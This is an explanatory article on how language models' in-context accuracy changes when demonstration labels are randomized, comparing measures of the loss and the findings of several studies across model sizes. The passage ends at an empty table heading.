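# Model capability and the performance lost when demonstration labels are random

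## The random-label test and how its result is measured

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a person can list a few reviews with the correct label after each, add a new review at the end, and let the model continue the text. Each input with its label is called a demonstration, and a prompt with no demonstrations is called a zero-shot prompt.

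The random-label test measures how much a model's accuracy depends on correct labels in its demonstrations. A researcher keeps the inputs, replaces the labels with random ones, and measures how far accuracy falls. The fall can be five percentage points or less, as Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), but in other experiments it is forty points or more. It does not simply grow or shrink as models become more capable, and the trend is hard to describe partly because it depends on how one computes the fall.

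### One prompt, three sets of labels

Here is a small sentiment prompt with its labels written three ways. The reviews and their order are the same in every version.

| Review in the prompt | Gold labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm, funny and over too soon." | positive | positive | negative |
| "I checked my watch six times." | negative | positive | positive |
| "The best thing she has ever done." | positive | negative | negative |
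| "A plot with no pulse." | negative | negative | positive |
| "I would happily see it again." | to be filled in | to be filled in | to be filled in |

Gold labels are the correct ones. Random labels are chosen by a coin toss for each review, so they carry no information about the inputs, although two of the four are correct here by chance. Flipped labels are always wrong, so they do carry information because they consistently follow the opposite rule. The researcher gets an answer for the last review by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next text and taking the more probable one. The correct answer is "positive" in all three columns.

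With two possible labels, random labelling leaves half the demonstrations correct on average. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a prompt with 50% of its labels flipped as a random-label prompt. With six possible labels, only one in six is correct on average. Chance also matters when the prompt is short. With two possible labels, four random labels will all be correct one time in sixteen. With sixteen demonstrations, the number Min and colleagues used by default, about eight will be correct, give or take two. They ran most of their experiments with five different sets of demonstrations to average out this variation.

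Researchers also mean different procedures by "random". Min and colleagues drew each label uniformly from the task's label set. Others shuffle the gold labels among the demonstrations, which keeps the count of each label the same. The choice can greatly change the measured loss. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested both procedures with GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on a three-way task of judging the sentiment of financial news. Accuracy fell from 80.2% with gold labels to 57.6% with shuffled labels and 33.6% with uniform draws, losses of about 23 and 47 points. Uniform draws break the link between inputs and labels, but they also change the mix of labels in the prompt, which has its own effect.

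Tasks without a fixed label set need another kind of corruption. For example, *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the correct answers to a set of science questions with related wrong ones, such as "tissues" instead of "cells". These labels are misleading but hardly random, because a related word still shows what type of answer is expected.

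### What the model could be using

During pretraining on a large part of the internet, a model processes many texts in which praise appears near the word "positive". This gives it a semantic prior, an expectation about which label suits an input. Demonstrations can help such a model without teaching it anything about films, by showing that the task is to classify sentiment and that the answer should be one word, either "positive" or "negative".

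Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. The model identifies a task it can already do and applies its prior. They contrast it with task learning, in which the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the pairs in the prompt. Their formal definition of task recognition is that the prediction depends on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, with no dependence on which label goes with which input:

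p(y | test input, the pairs) = p(y | test input, the inputs, the labels)

Under that equation, shuffling the labels changes nothing, apart from any effect of their order. Drawing labels uniformly at random should change little, as long as every label still appears.

So the two mechanisms make different predictions. Take a model that scores 80% on a balanced two-label task with gold labels. If it works by task recognition alone, it should score about 80% with random labels, and about 80% with flipped ones. If it works by task learning alone, random labels leave it nothing to learn and it falls to guessing, 50%. Flipped labels should take it all the way down to 20%, because it now applies the opposite rule as competently as it applied the right one. (This assumes that the researcher goes on scoring against the correct answers, as Lu and colleagues did.)

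Most models are presumably somewhere in between, which makes their random-label results ambiguous. A fall from 80% to 65% could mean that the model relies heavily on the pairs in the prompt, or equally that its prior for the task is so weak that even a slight influence from the pairs changes its answers. To separate these explanations, Pan and colleagues added a condition that replaces the label words with numbers, letters or symbols, so that the prior doesn't favour any label and only the pairs can help. They had to reassign the symbols for every prompt because they found that models associate even "0" with negative. Lu and colleagues did much the same with "foo" and "bar".

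Another way to expose the prior is to compare accuracy under correct labels with accuracy under swapped ones. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) does this for a task in which a model has to tell which of two disturbances a researcher has applied to its internal activity. The paper likens the swapped condition to the Stroop test of 1935, in which people who can read are slower and make more mistakes when a colour word and its ink disagree. A model with no prior would do equally well with correct and swapped labels, so the gap in accuracy measures the prior's strength. Control labels such as "X" and "Y" then test whether the gap comes from the meaning of the words.

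The boundary between task recognition and task learning is still not perfectly sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern to a concept from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

### Two opposite curves called U-shaped

Susceptibility is how far misleading context moves a model away from the correct answer. When the misleading context is a set of random labels, one can measure susceptibility by the label drop, which is accuracy with gold labels minus accuracy with random labels. A plot of susceptibility against capability is U-shaped if the weakest and strongest models are misled most, and an inverted U if the models in the middle are misled most.

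Many papers plot accuracy on the misleading task, which falls as susceptibility rises. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks that had shown inverse scaling, meaning that larger models did worse on them than smaller ones. On six of the eleven, accuracy fell and then rose again at the largest size. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, so they give its answer and get the real question wrong. The largest can ignore the distractor. Accuracy is therefore lowest where models are most misled, so a U in accuracy corresponds to an inverted U in susceptibility.

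Accuracy can also rise and then fall. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran the contest that produced the eleven tasks, call this inverted-U scaling and treat it as the worrying case. The same result plotted as susceptibility is U-shaped. "U-shaped" in an abstract can therefore describe opposite findings, depending on whether the vertical axis shows accuracy or susceptibility. It also helps to check what the misleading context was, since none of the eleven tasks uses random labels.

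Turning the accuracy curve upside down gives the susceptibility curve only if the clean score also stays roughly level, because susceptibility is the clean score minus the misled score. Suppose three models all score 80% on a clean prompt and 70%, 50% and 70% on a misleading one. Their susceptibilities are 10, 30 and 10 points, an inverted U. If the clean scores are instead 55%, 75% and 95%, and the misled scores 50%, 60% and 70%, accuracy under misleading context improves with each model, but susceptibility still grows, from 5 points to 15 to 25.

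The numbers in that example are invented, but real models have shown the same pattern. McKenzie and colleagues cite tests of Codex, a model trained further on Python code. Larger versions wrote more correct programs even when the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the gap between their results with buggy and clean prompts also widened. Whether the larger versions count as more robust therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the score with buggy prompts or by the gap.

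### Four ways to state the loss

The raw label drop is the simplest measure:

label drop = gold − random

The absolute drop is the loss in percentage points, with no further adjustment. But a 15-point drop from a score of 90 may not mean the same as a 15-point drop from a score of 60.

To deal with this, one can divide by the starting score and get the share of performance lost:

share lost = (gold − random) / gold

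*PromptRobust* (Zhu et al., 2023) introduced this quantity as the Performance Drop Rate, to compare attacks on prompts across models and datasets with very different baselines. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) still uses it, to measure the change in classification accuracy after an instruction is reworded. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the measure is asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a loss of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a loss of −700%, so a few lucky gains can dominate an average. The rate is also undefined when the clean score is zero. These problems matter mainly when the rate is computed item by item and then averaged. A more basic problem for label experiments is that the formula measures the loss relative to zero rather than to chance. On a two-label task, a model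 that falls from 90% to 50% and one that falls from 60% to 50% have both lost their entire advantage over chance, but the formula gives 44% for the first and 17% for the second.

Yoo and colleagues proposed two further measures. Label-correctness sensitivity starts from a series of prompts in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the demonstrations have correct labels. One fits a straight line through the resulting scores,

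y = β₀ + β₁s

where y is the performance and s the percentage of correct labels. The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. A slope of 0.3 means that each additional percentage point of wrong labels costs three tenths of a point of accuracy, or 30 points over the whole range.

Fitting a line across several levels of label correctness uses more data than a single comparison, but on a two-label task the lowest level, 0% correct, flips every label. The slope therefore mixes the effect of uninformative labels with the effect of labels that teach the opposite rule, and a model could respond quite differently to the two. A straight line can also fit the scores poorly. GPT-NeoX on the financial-news task scored 25.0, 37.6, 42.4, 79.5 and 80.2% with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of labels correct. The fitted slope is 0.61, but the score rises 37 points between 50% and 75% correct labels and less than one point after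 that. At one third correct, the level expected from uniform random labels on a three-way task, the line predicts about 43%, but the measured score with random labels was 33.6%.

The other measure is the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER:

GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

The denominator is the performance gained from correctly labeled demonstrations over a prompt with none. The numerator is the part of that gain lost when random labels replace the correct ones. A ratio of 0 means that random labels do as well as correct ones, and a ratio of 1 means that they do no better than no demonstrations. Min and colleagues sometimes report the complement, the share of the gain that remains. Yoo and colleagues clip the ratio to between 0 and 1.

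The clipping hides cases where the ratio no longer makes sense. In MRPC, one of the datasets, the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. GPT-NeoX scored 68.4% on it with no demonstrations, 53.6% with gold labels and 35.6% with random ones. Switching from gold to random labels therefore lowered the score by 18 points, a large drop. But even the gold-label demonstrations made the score worse, so the ratio's denominator is negative. The ratio comes out at −1.2, and clipping changes it to 0, the value for labels that do not matter. The zero-shot score was itself something of an accident, because the F1 score of 40.6 that accompanies it is exactly what results from giving every pair the same answer when 68.4% of the pairs share that answer.

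Macro-F1 (F1 below) is an average over the labels that gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Min and colleagues used it for classification, whereas Yoo and colleagues used accuracy. The choice can reverse the result. On ethos-race, a small hate-speech dataset, GPT-NeoX's accuracy fell from 78.2% with gold labels to 61.4% with random ones, a label drop of 17 points, but its F1 rose from 43.9 to 45.9. The gold-label accuracy was identical in all five runs, which together with the F1 score again fits a model that always gives the more common answer. Random labels stopped the model from doing this and so lowered its accuracy, but it is hard to see that loss as evidence that the model had been learning from the gold labels. Yoo and colleagues checked how far label imbalance accounts for their results by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for the imbalanced datasets. Sensitivity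 fell but stayed clearly above zero, at 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for the smaller GPT-J.

### A worked example in which the measures disagree

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of baseline scores from which three of the measures can be computed side by side. The paper studies how models represent a task internally, but it also reports how Meta's Llama models scored on about fifty simple tasks with ten demonstrations, with the same ten demonstrations after their labels were shuffled, and with no demonstrations. Most of the tasks have open answers, such as the capital of a country, the plural of a noun, or the Spanish for an English word. After shuffling, a prompt might pair Japan with Santiago and Chile with Paris.

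| Base model | Gold | Shuffled | Zero-shot | Label drop | Share lost | GLER, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6% | 13.0% | 17.8% | 52.6 points | 80% | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.3% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 60.0 points | 80% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 62.2 points | 76% | 0.90 |

Whether wrong labels do more damage to larger models depends on the measure. The label drop grows by nearly ten points from the smallest model to the largest, but the share lost shrinks slightly, and GLER shrinks with each increase in model size.

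From the smallest model to the largest, the gold score rises by 16.5 points and the shuffled score by 6.9, so the gap between them widens. The share lost falls because the gold score grows by a quarter and the shuffled score by half. GLER falls because the shuffled score starts below the zero-shot score and ends above it. The 1B model does worse with ten shuffled-label demonstrations than with none, so its GLER is above 1, but would be 1 in the clipped version.

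The scores have standard errors of one to two points. If we treat the errors as independent, which is crude because all the models did the same tasks, the rise in the label drop is nearly three times its standard error, while the fall in the share lost is only about one and a half times its standard error. The share lost is better described as flat. In the same table, for the "Instruct" versions of these models, which have had further training to follow instructions, the share lost rises instead, from 76% at 1B and 3B to 79% at 8B. Their label drop still rises with size (52.6, 60.4 and 66.6 points) and their GLER still falls (0.98, 0.88 and 0.87).

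GLER is especially weak here because it depends on the choice of zero-shot prompt. In this experiment that prompt is just the bare query, such as "Egypt", with no hint that the task is capitals, so low scores are inevitable. Davidson and colleagues also measured zero-shot performance with a short written instruction. Averaged over the five best instructions, the base models score 54.8%, 71.1% and 76.7%. With those figures in the denominator, GLER becomes 4.9, 14.1 and 11.5, which peaks at the middle model, and clipping would turn all three values into 1. The same gold and shuffled scores can therefore produce a falling trend, an inverted U or, with clipping, a flat line, depending on which zero-shot prompt is used.

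Of the four measures, the label drop is the safest starting point because it needs the fewest assumptions, provided that the gold, random and chance scores appear next to it. A trend that appears in only one of the ratios is suspect.

### Models with nothing to lose

A model that guesses with gold labels will also guess with random labels, so its label drop is zero, the same as a perfectly robust model's. GPT-NeoX scored 51.9% with gold labels and 51.1% with random ones on a two-label task of matching medical questions. On a question-sorting task with more labels, where it did far better than chance, it fell from 67.4% to 42.6%. The smaller drop on the medical task doesn't show that the model was more robust there, because its score was close to chance even with gold labels.

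This floor effect is common. Min and colleagues note that several of their models were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets, and they give those results less weight. Yoo and colleagues plotted sensitivity against how far each gold score was above a random baseline, and found that the models could barely do the tasks with a slope under 0.1. They advise running the test on tasks that the model can solve.

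Floor effects also distort the curve in a predictable direction. As long as random labels do not push a model below chance, the label drop cannot exceed the gold score minus chance, which is a small gap for weak models. If the weakest models in a plot score at chance, the drop will start near zero and rise, however the models use the labels. If the strongest models are robust, the result is an inverted U whose left half is an artefact. A U-shaped curve is much harder to get by accident, because it requires weak models that do well with gold labels and badly with random ones. The Llama table shows that such models exist when the tasks are easy enough. The 1B model's gold score was over fifty points above chance.

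Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, observe that researchers often try many prompts and report the best score. The fair way to decide whether a model is at chance is to compare that score with the best score from equally many random guessers. On a two-label test with 100 items, the best of ten guessers will score 57.5% on average, compared with 50% for a single guesser. In Yauney and Mimno's experiments with six models of about seven billion parameters, 56 of the 255 results that beat the ordinary chance level failed to beat this stricter one.

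Choosing a prompt by its score can create a misleading label drop in the random-label test. Suppose a researcher picks the best of ten prompts using gold labels, on a model that is guessing, and then randomises the labels in that prompt. The score will tend to fall from 57.5% to 50%, a label drop of 7.5 points, even though the model learned nothing from the labels. Small test sets add noise even when nobody selects prompts. Lu and colleagues used 100 test items per dataset so that they could cover more datasets and models, and a score near 50% on 100 items has a standard error of five points. A drop of two or three points on a single dataset of that size is therefore very weak evidence that the labels matter. Averages over many datasets are less noisy.

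### Why size is hard to isolate

Researchers cannot vary a model's capability directly. They usually compare models by parameter count, but these models also differ in other ways. A model family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe. Comparisons within a family come closest to varying size alone.

Models from different families differ in training data as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues plot their results against training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, because it predicts performance better than parameter count does. But they warn that comparing families on that scale can mislead, since developers divide compute between model size and data in different proportions. The size comparison in Yoo and colleagues runs from GPT-2 XL, at 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, at 175 billion, with three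 open models from a different developer in between. Any bend in that line could reflect a change in training data as easily as a change in size. As an example of how much this can matter, the older Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters has a label drop of 60.0 points in the table from Davidson and colleagues, the same as Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half its size.

Tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can also change the label drop. Davidson and colleagues tested one seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, at four stages of this process. Its label drop was 55.8 points before tuning and 61.1 at the end, with no change in size. This 5-point increase is close to the 7-point difference between the Llama base models at 1B and 3B. A chart that compares a small raw model with a large tuned one therefore can't separate the effect of size from the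 effect of tuning. Lu and colleagues declined to compare GPT-3 with its tuned relative InstructGPT because OpenAI had not disclosed whether the underlying models were the same or how large the InstructGPT models were.

Tokenizers are a less obvious influence on the result. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that a model reads and predicts, and each model family has its own. A label such as "positive" may be one piece for one family, while a rarer label word may be two or three. The probability of a longer label is a product of several probabilities, so it tends to be lower, and the model is less likely to choose it for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations. Min and colleagues corrected for length, but Yoo and colleagues did not, after finding that the correction did not always improve performance. Demonstrations with gold labels may partly offset this bias while those with random labels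 may not, so the number of pieces in a label could affect the label drop.

Even the Llama models compared above differ in more than size. The 1B and 3B models belong to a later release than the 8B model, and Davidson and colleagues describe them as distilled, meaning they were trained partly on the outputs of a larger model. PaLM allows a better comparison of sizes, since its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. But three sizes are the fewest that can show a curve changing direction, and one unlucky score in the middle would be enough to produce that change.

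## Experiments that replace labels with random ones

### Small average losses

In the first large random-label test, whether the labels were correct hardly mattered. Min and colleagues ran six language models: GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), MetaICL (GPT-2 Large with extra training), GPT-J (6 billion), two of Meta's fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). They count these as twelve models because they used each one in two ways. The direct method, which is the usual one, compares the probabilities of the labels after the input. The channel method puts each label before the input and compares how probable the input is after it, so a review praising a film should be more probable after "positive" than after "negative".

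The tests covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Nearly every model lost between 0 and 5 points when random labels replaced the gold ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. On a smaller set of tasks, Min and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. The loss stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, except in classification with four demonstrations, where it was 4.4 points. They attributed this larger loss to the high variance of such short prompts.

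MetaICL lost least, 0.1 to 0.9 points. Its developers had trained GPT-2 Large further on many labelled datasets, each laid out as demonstrations in a prompt. The two models are the same size, so any difference between them has to come from this training. Min and colleagues suspect that it teaches a model to use the easy parts of a prompt, such as the format, and to ignore which label goes with which input. (Their appendix gives a higher loss, 1.9 points, for MetaICL with the channel method on classification tasks, and doesn't explain the difference. GPT-J lost 5.0 points with the same method.)

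It is hard to tell from these results whether the loss varies with model size. The paper shows each model's loss in a bar chart and prints few of the values. In a reply to reviewers, Min and colleagues write that absolute losses are similar across sizes, and that relative losses are larger in larger models because those models have higher scores. The claim about relative losses seems backwards. If absolute losses are similar, larger models lose a slightly smaller share of their higher scores.

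The comparison is also weakest for the largest models. To save resources, Min and colleagues ran GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six datasets, with three sets of demonstrations instead of five. Three of the six were classification tasks: the paraphrase task MRPC, a set of tweets to sort into hateful and not hateful, and RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks were hard for models of that period. When Yoo and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX with gold labels, it scored only 57% on RTE and 58% on the tweets, where random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3 may well have done better, but if it didn't, its score had little room to fall when the labels were random.

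Changing other parts of the prompt lowered scores more than randomizing the labels did. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from news articles, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in every set-up except MetaICL with the direct method. When they replaced the label words with random English words, models using the direct method fell 5 to 16 points below their random-label scores. Models using the channel method lost at most 2 points, perhaps because they never have to produce the label. When the prompt listed inputs without labels, models did no better than with no demonstrations. Most of the benefit of demonstrations therefore came from showing real inputs and real label words in the right format, even when the labels were on the wrong inputs.

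GPT-J did not quite fit this account. Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations whose labels were all wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. Even with random labels instead of all wrong ones, it lost nearly 14 points on the financial-news dataset, the largest loss in the study.

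### Large losses on individual tasks

Yoo and colleagues argued that averaging over many datasets had hidden losses like this one. They ran GPT-J and GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, again with 16 demonstrations and mostly with the direct method, and looked at each dataset separately. The average sensitivity was about 0.31, meaning that accuracy was about 31 points lower when none of the labels in the prompt were correct than when all of them were.

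Their full results also include two kinds of random labels, those drawn uniformly and those shuffled among the demonstrations. Here are the label drops for some of the datasets, in percentage points. The average covers 16 datasets, because the GPT-J scores printed for the seventeenth are a copy of another dataset's.

| Task | GPT-J (6B), uniform | GPT-NeoX (20B), uniform | GPT-J, shuffled | GPT-NeoX, shuffled |
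|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 36.7 | 3.3 | 26.2 | 4.0 |
| Financial news | 50.7 | 46.6 | 26.1 | 22.7 |
| Types of question | 21.2 | 24.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SICK) | 9.9 | 18.3 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Hate speech about religion | 29.0 | 47.2 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Matching medical questions | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 18.7 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

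When labels are drawn uniformly, these average drops are several times larger than those in the earlier study. Shuffling the labels instead cuts the drops by more than half, so much of the loss under uniform draws comes from the changed mix of labels. This is clearest in the hate-speech datasets, where one label is much more common than the other. Min and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind. When they drew random labels in proportion to their true frequencies, GPT-J's loss with the channel method shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

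With uniform draws the larger model loses slightly less on average than the smaller one, and with shuffled labels it loses slightly more. Neither difference means much, since scores on many of these datasets vary by ten points or more from one set of demonstrations to the next. On film reviews the larger model loses 3 points and the smaller one loses 37, but on SICK with uniform draws the larger model loses nearly twice as much as the smaller one. Yoo and colleagues warn that the version of GPT-NeoX they ran performs worse than the original, which makes the models harder to compare.

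*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* tests size more directly, with five models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3. It predicts that larger models will be less sensitive to labels because they have more prior knowledge to draw on, and its abstract names model size as one of the factors behind more "noise-resilient" in-context learning. In its results, however, sensitivity generally increased with size up to GPT-J's 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, while accuracy with gold labels kept rising.

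One could reconcile the two statements by taking resilience to mean losing a smaller share of the gold score, which happens if the loss stays level while that score rises. But that would apply only above 6 billion parameters, where the evidence comes from two further models on six datasets, and Yoo and colleagues could run one of those models only once. That is weak support for the idea that size protects a model from random labels.

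The evidence on prompting methods is stronger, and it helps to explain why the two studies disagree. The channel method, calibration (a correction for a model's tendency to favour certain labels whatever the input) and more detailed task descriptions all lowered sensitivity in both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, while more demonstrations raised it. Yoo and colleagues found that random labels reduced performance only a little when they used the channel method, F1 and five of the original datasets, but a great deal when they used the direct method, accuracy and all 17 datasets.

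### A gap that widens with size

Pan and colleagues mainly varied model size. They tested 14 models from three families: GPT-3 in four sizes (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's first Llama models in four sizes (7 to 65 billion), and Meta's OPT in six sizes (350 million to 66 billion). They used 16 classification datasets, with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. Each test item had its own set of demonstrations, so the results did not depend on a single lucky or unlucky prompt.

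As the models grew, average accuracy across the datasets stayed roughly level with random labels and rose with gold labels. The gap was negligible for small models with 8 demonstrations and widened with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Pan and colleagues think this did not show up in the earlier study because most of its models had 13 billion parameters or fewer and most of its prompts had 16 demonstrations.

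The larger models did no worse than the smaller ones on random-label prompts. Their performance dropped more when random labels replaced correct ones only because they had gained more from the correct labels.

With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 points above guessing, and the smallest OPT model about 5. These scores could have fallen further, so a floor effect doesn't fully explain the small gap among the smallest models. A small gap is also what one would expect if these models were mostly recognising tasks they had already learned.

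It is harder to tell how large the gaps became, because the paper plots the averages without listing their values, and its tables for individual datasets repeat the same runs of numbers under several different names, evidently a copying error. The OPT curves are also noisy, and Pan and colleagues suspect the cause is that those models had too little training.

They conclude that task recognition doesn't improve much with scale. That is a little surprising, since a larger model should have better priors about sentiment or hate speech, and so should do better when it ignores the input-label pairs. The score could also stay level because the priors improve while the random labels influence the answer more. The random-label score alone can't distinguish these cases.

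Pan and colleagues measured task learning using prompts with abstract labels such as numbers. Small models did about equally badly however many demonstrations they had, and mostly scored lower than with random labels in ordinary words. Large models improved steeply with more demonstrations. With 16, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their gold-label scores, though the largest Llama model did not. The improvement was greater on sentiment tasks than on harder tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues inferred that task learning emerges only with scale.

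Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, offer a different explanation for the poor results of small models. They treat a model's prediction as the product of two parts:

p(label | input, demonstrations) ∝ q(label | input, demonstrations) × p(label | input)

The last term is the prior, which measures how well the label word suits the input before the model has seen any demonstrations. The term before it is what the demonstrations add, which Marinescu and colleagues assume is roughly the same whatever words serve as labels. On this view, a small model with abstract labels may be learning from the pairs, but its prior is so low that it doesn't catch up with a model given meaningful label words.

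To test this, they needed label words of varying quality, so they wrote a search procedure that tries words from the model's vocabulary and keeps those that best fit a small set of sentences already sorted into categories. With 10 sentences, the search for the largest model returned near-nonsense for a three-way emotion task: "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy". With 40 it found "panic", "rage" and "Cheers", and with 70 "fear", "angry" and "happy". They then labeled up to 40 demonstrations with these words for Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

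Accuracy on the three-way task rose with more demonstrations at all three model sizes, for nearly every set of labels. Label sets that started higher generally stayed higher. The 70-billion-parameter model learned faster, and label sets of middling quality gained the most, 15 to 25 points. But on a five-way version of the task, the smallest model's accuracy stayed flat as demonstrations were added. None of its label sets had reached 40% on that version without demonstrations.

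Marinescu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that small models cannot learn from the pairs at all, though size still affects how quickly they learn. They used only one artificial dataset, and the 70-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, which may account for part of its advantage. They didn't test random labels, and their explanation doesn't account for the widening gap between gold and random labels, because both kinds of prompt use the same label words and so start from the same prior.

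### Probabilities fall before accuracy does

Accuracy can hide the effect of random labels. Suppose a model on a two-label task gives the correct label a probability of 95% after demonstrations with gold labels and 60% after demonstrations with random labels. It chooses the correct label both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, even though its confidence is much lower.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the example above it falls by ln(0.95/0.60), or 0.46. They tested the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. Testing every number took little extra computation,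 because a language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, so one pass over a long prompt also gives its prediction for each label along the way. They averaged the random-label results over 500 sets of demonstrations.

They drew the random labels from the training data, which keeps the usual mix of labels on average, so the losses don't come from a shift in that mix, whereas many of the losses in the uniform-draw experiments did. The table shows how much log-likelihood the models lost at the maximum prompt length. It leaves out four tasks about how two sentences relate, because the smaller models could barely do them with gold labels.

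| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Financial news | Hate speech | News topics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
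| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

The average loss grows with model size in both families, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' findings. For Llama-2 70B, a loss of 0.55 means that random labels multiply the typical probability of the correct answer by about 0.58. This model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, including the four not shown in the table.

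Results on individual tasks are less consistent. Within Llama-2, the loss rises steadily with size on hate speech, but the middle size has the largest loss on the subjectivity task and the smallest on financial news. With only three sizes, a U-shaped pattern on a single task is not much evidence. Model family also matters as much as size. Falcon 40B loses no more on average than Llama-2 7B, although the two may have been given different numbers of demonstrations, since that number depends on how much text fits in a model's context.

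The instruction-tuned Falcon models lose less performance on average than their untuned counterparts when labels are random. In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, tuning had the opposite effect on OLMo-2, increasing the label drop. These results may not really conflict, since the tasks and measures differ. A very small loss, such as 0.02 on hate speech, may also be a floor effect.

The effect on accuracy was weaker. On film reviews, random labels made all the Falcon models less certain, but only Falcon 40B lost much accuracy. The Llama models lost accuracy more often, in some cases falling almost to the level of guessing. Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues had found so little effect: they didn't look at probabilities, they used only 16 demonstrations when the effect grows with more, only one of their models had over 20 billion parameters, and some of their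 tasks were too hard for the models they tested.

To check that models can learn from the pairs at all, Kossen and colleagues built a task for which no model could have a prior. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models which author had written each one. Every model except Falcon 7B Instruct did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Like the results on label words, this suggests that models with only a few billion parameters can learn a new link between inputs and labels, though less well than larger ones.

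They also flipped the labels and scored the models on whether they followed the reversed rule. With enough demonstrations, models followed it significantly more often than chance, but they remained less certain than with the ordinary rule. This difference levelled off before the prompt was full, so more demonstrations would probably not have removed it. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped labels but more slowly than ordinary ones. Telling the models about the reversal helped when the prompt contained few demonstrations, but not when it contained many.

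The loss of certainty did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. Kossen and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised the entropy of Llama-2 by 0.52 at 7 billion parameters, 0.48 at 13 billion and 0.17 at 70 billion. On hate speech, the increase grew with size, from 0.10 to 0.19 to 0.26.

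In a last experiment, the rule changed partway through the prompt. Even after equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, the models leaned towards whichever rule they had seen last. If later demonstrations count for more, results with random labels depend partly on whether the last few labels happen to be right, and a short prompt will give noisier results than the number of correct labels suggests.

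### A U-shaped result from three models

A recent experiment shows the weakest models losing more than those in the middle, which none of the experiments described so far shows when averaged over tasks. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) mainly studies prompts in which every demonstration has the same label, but includes random labels as a comparison. The task is to sort short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" into dog, cat, bird or fish. Each prompt has eight demonstrations, and each condition has 20 test items and 10 random seeds, which vary the prompt.

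Liu reports both accuracy, which only requires the model to rank the correct label above the other three, and the probability the model assigns to the correct label among all possible next words. "Balanced" here means correct labels in equal numbers.

| Model | Probability, balanced | Probability, random | Share lost | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, random | Label drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
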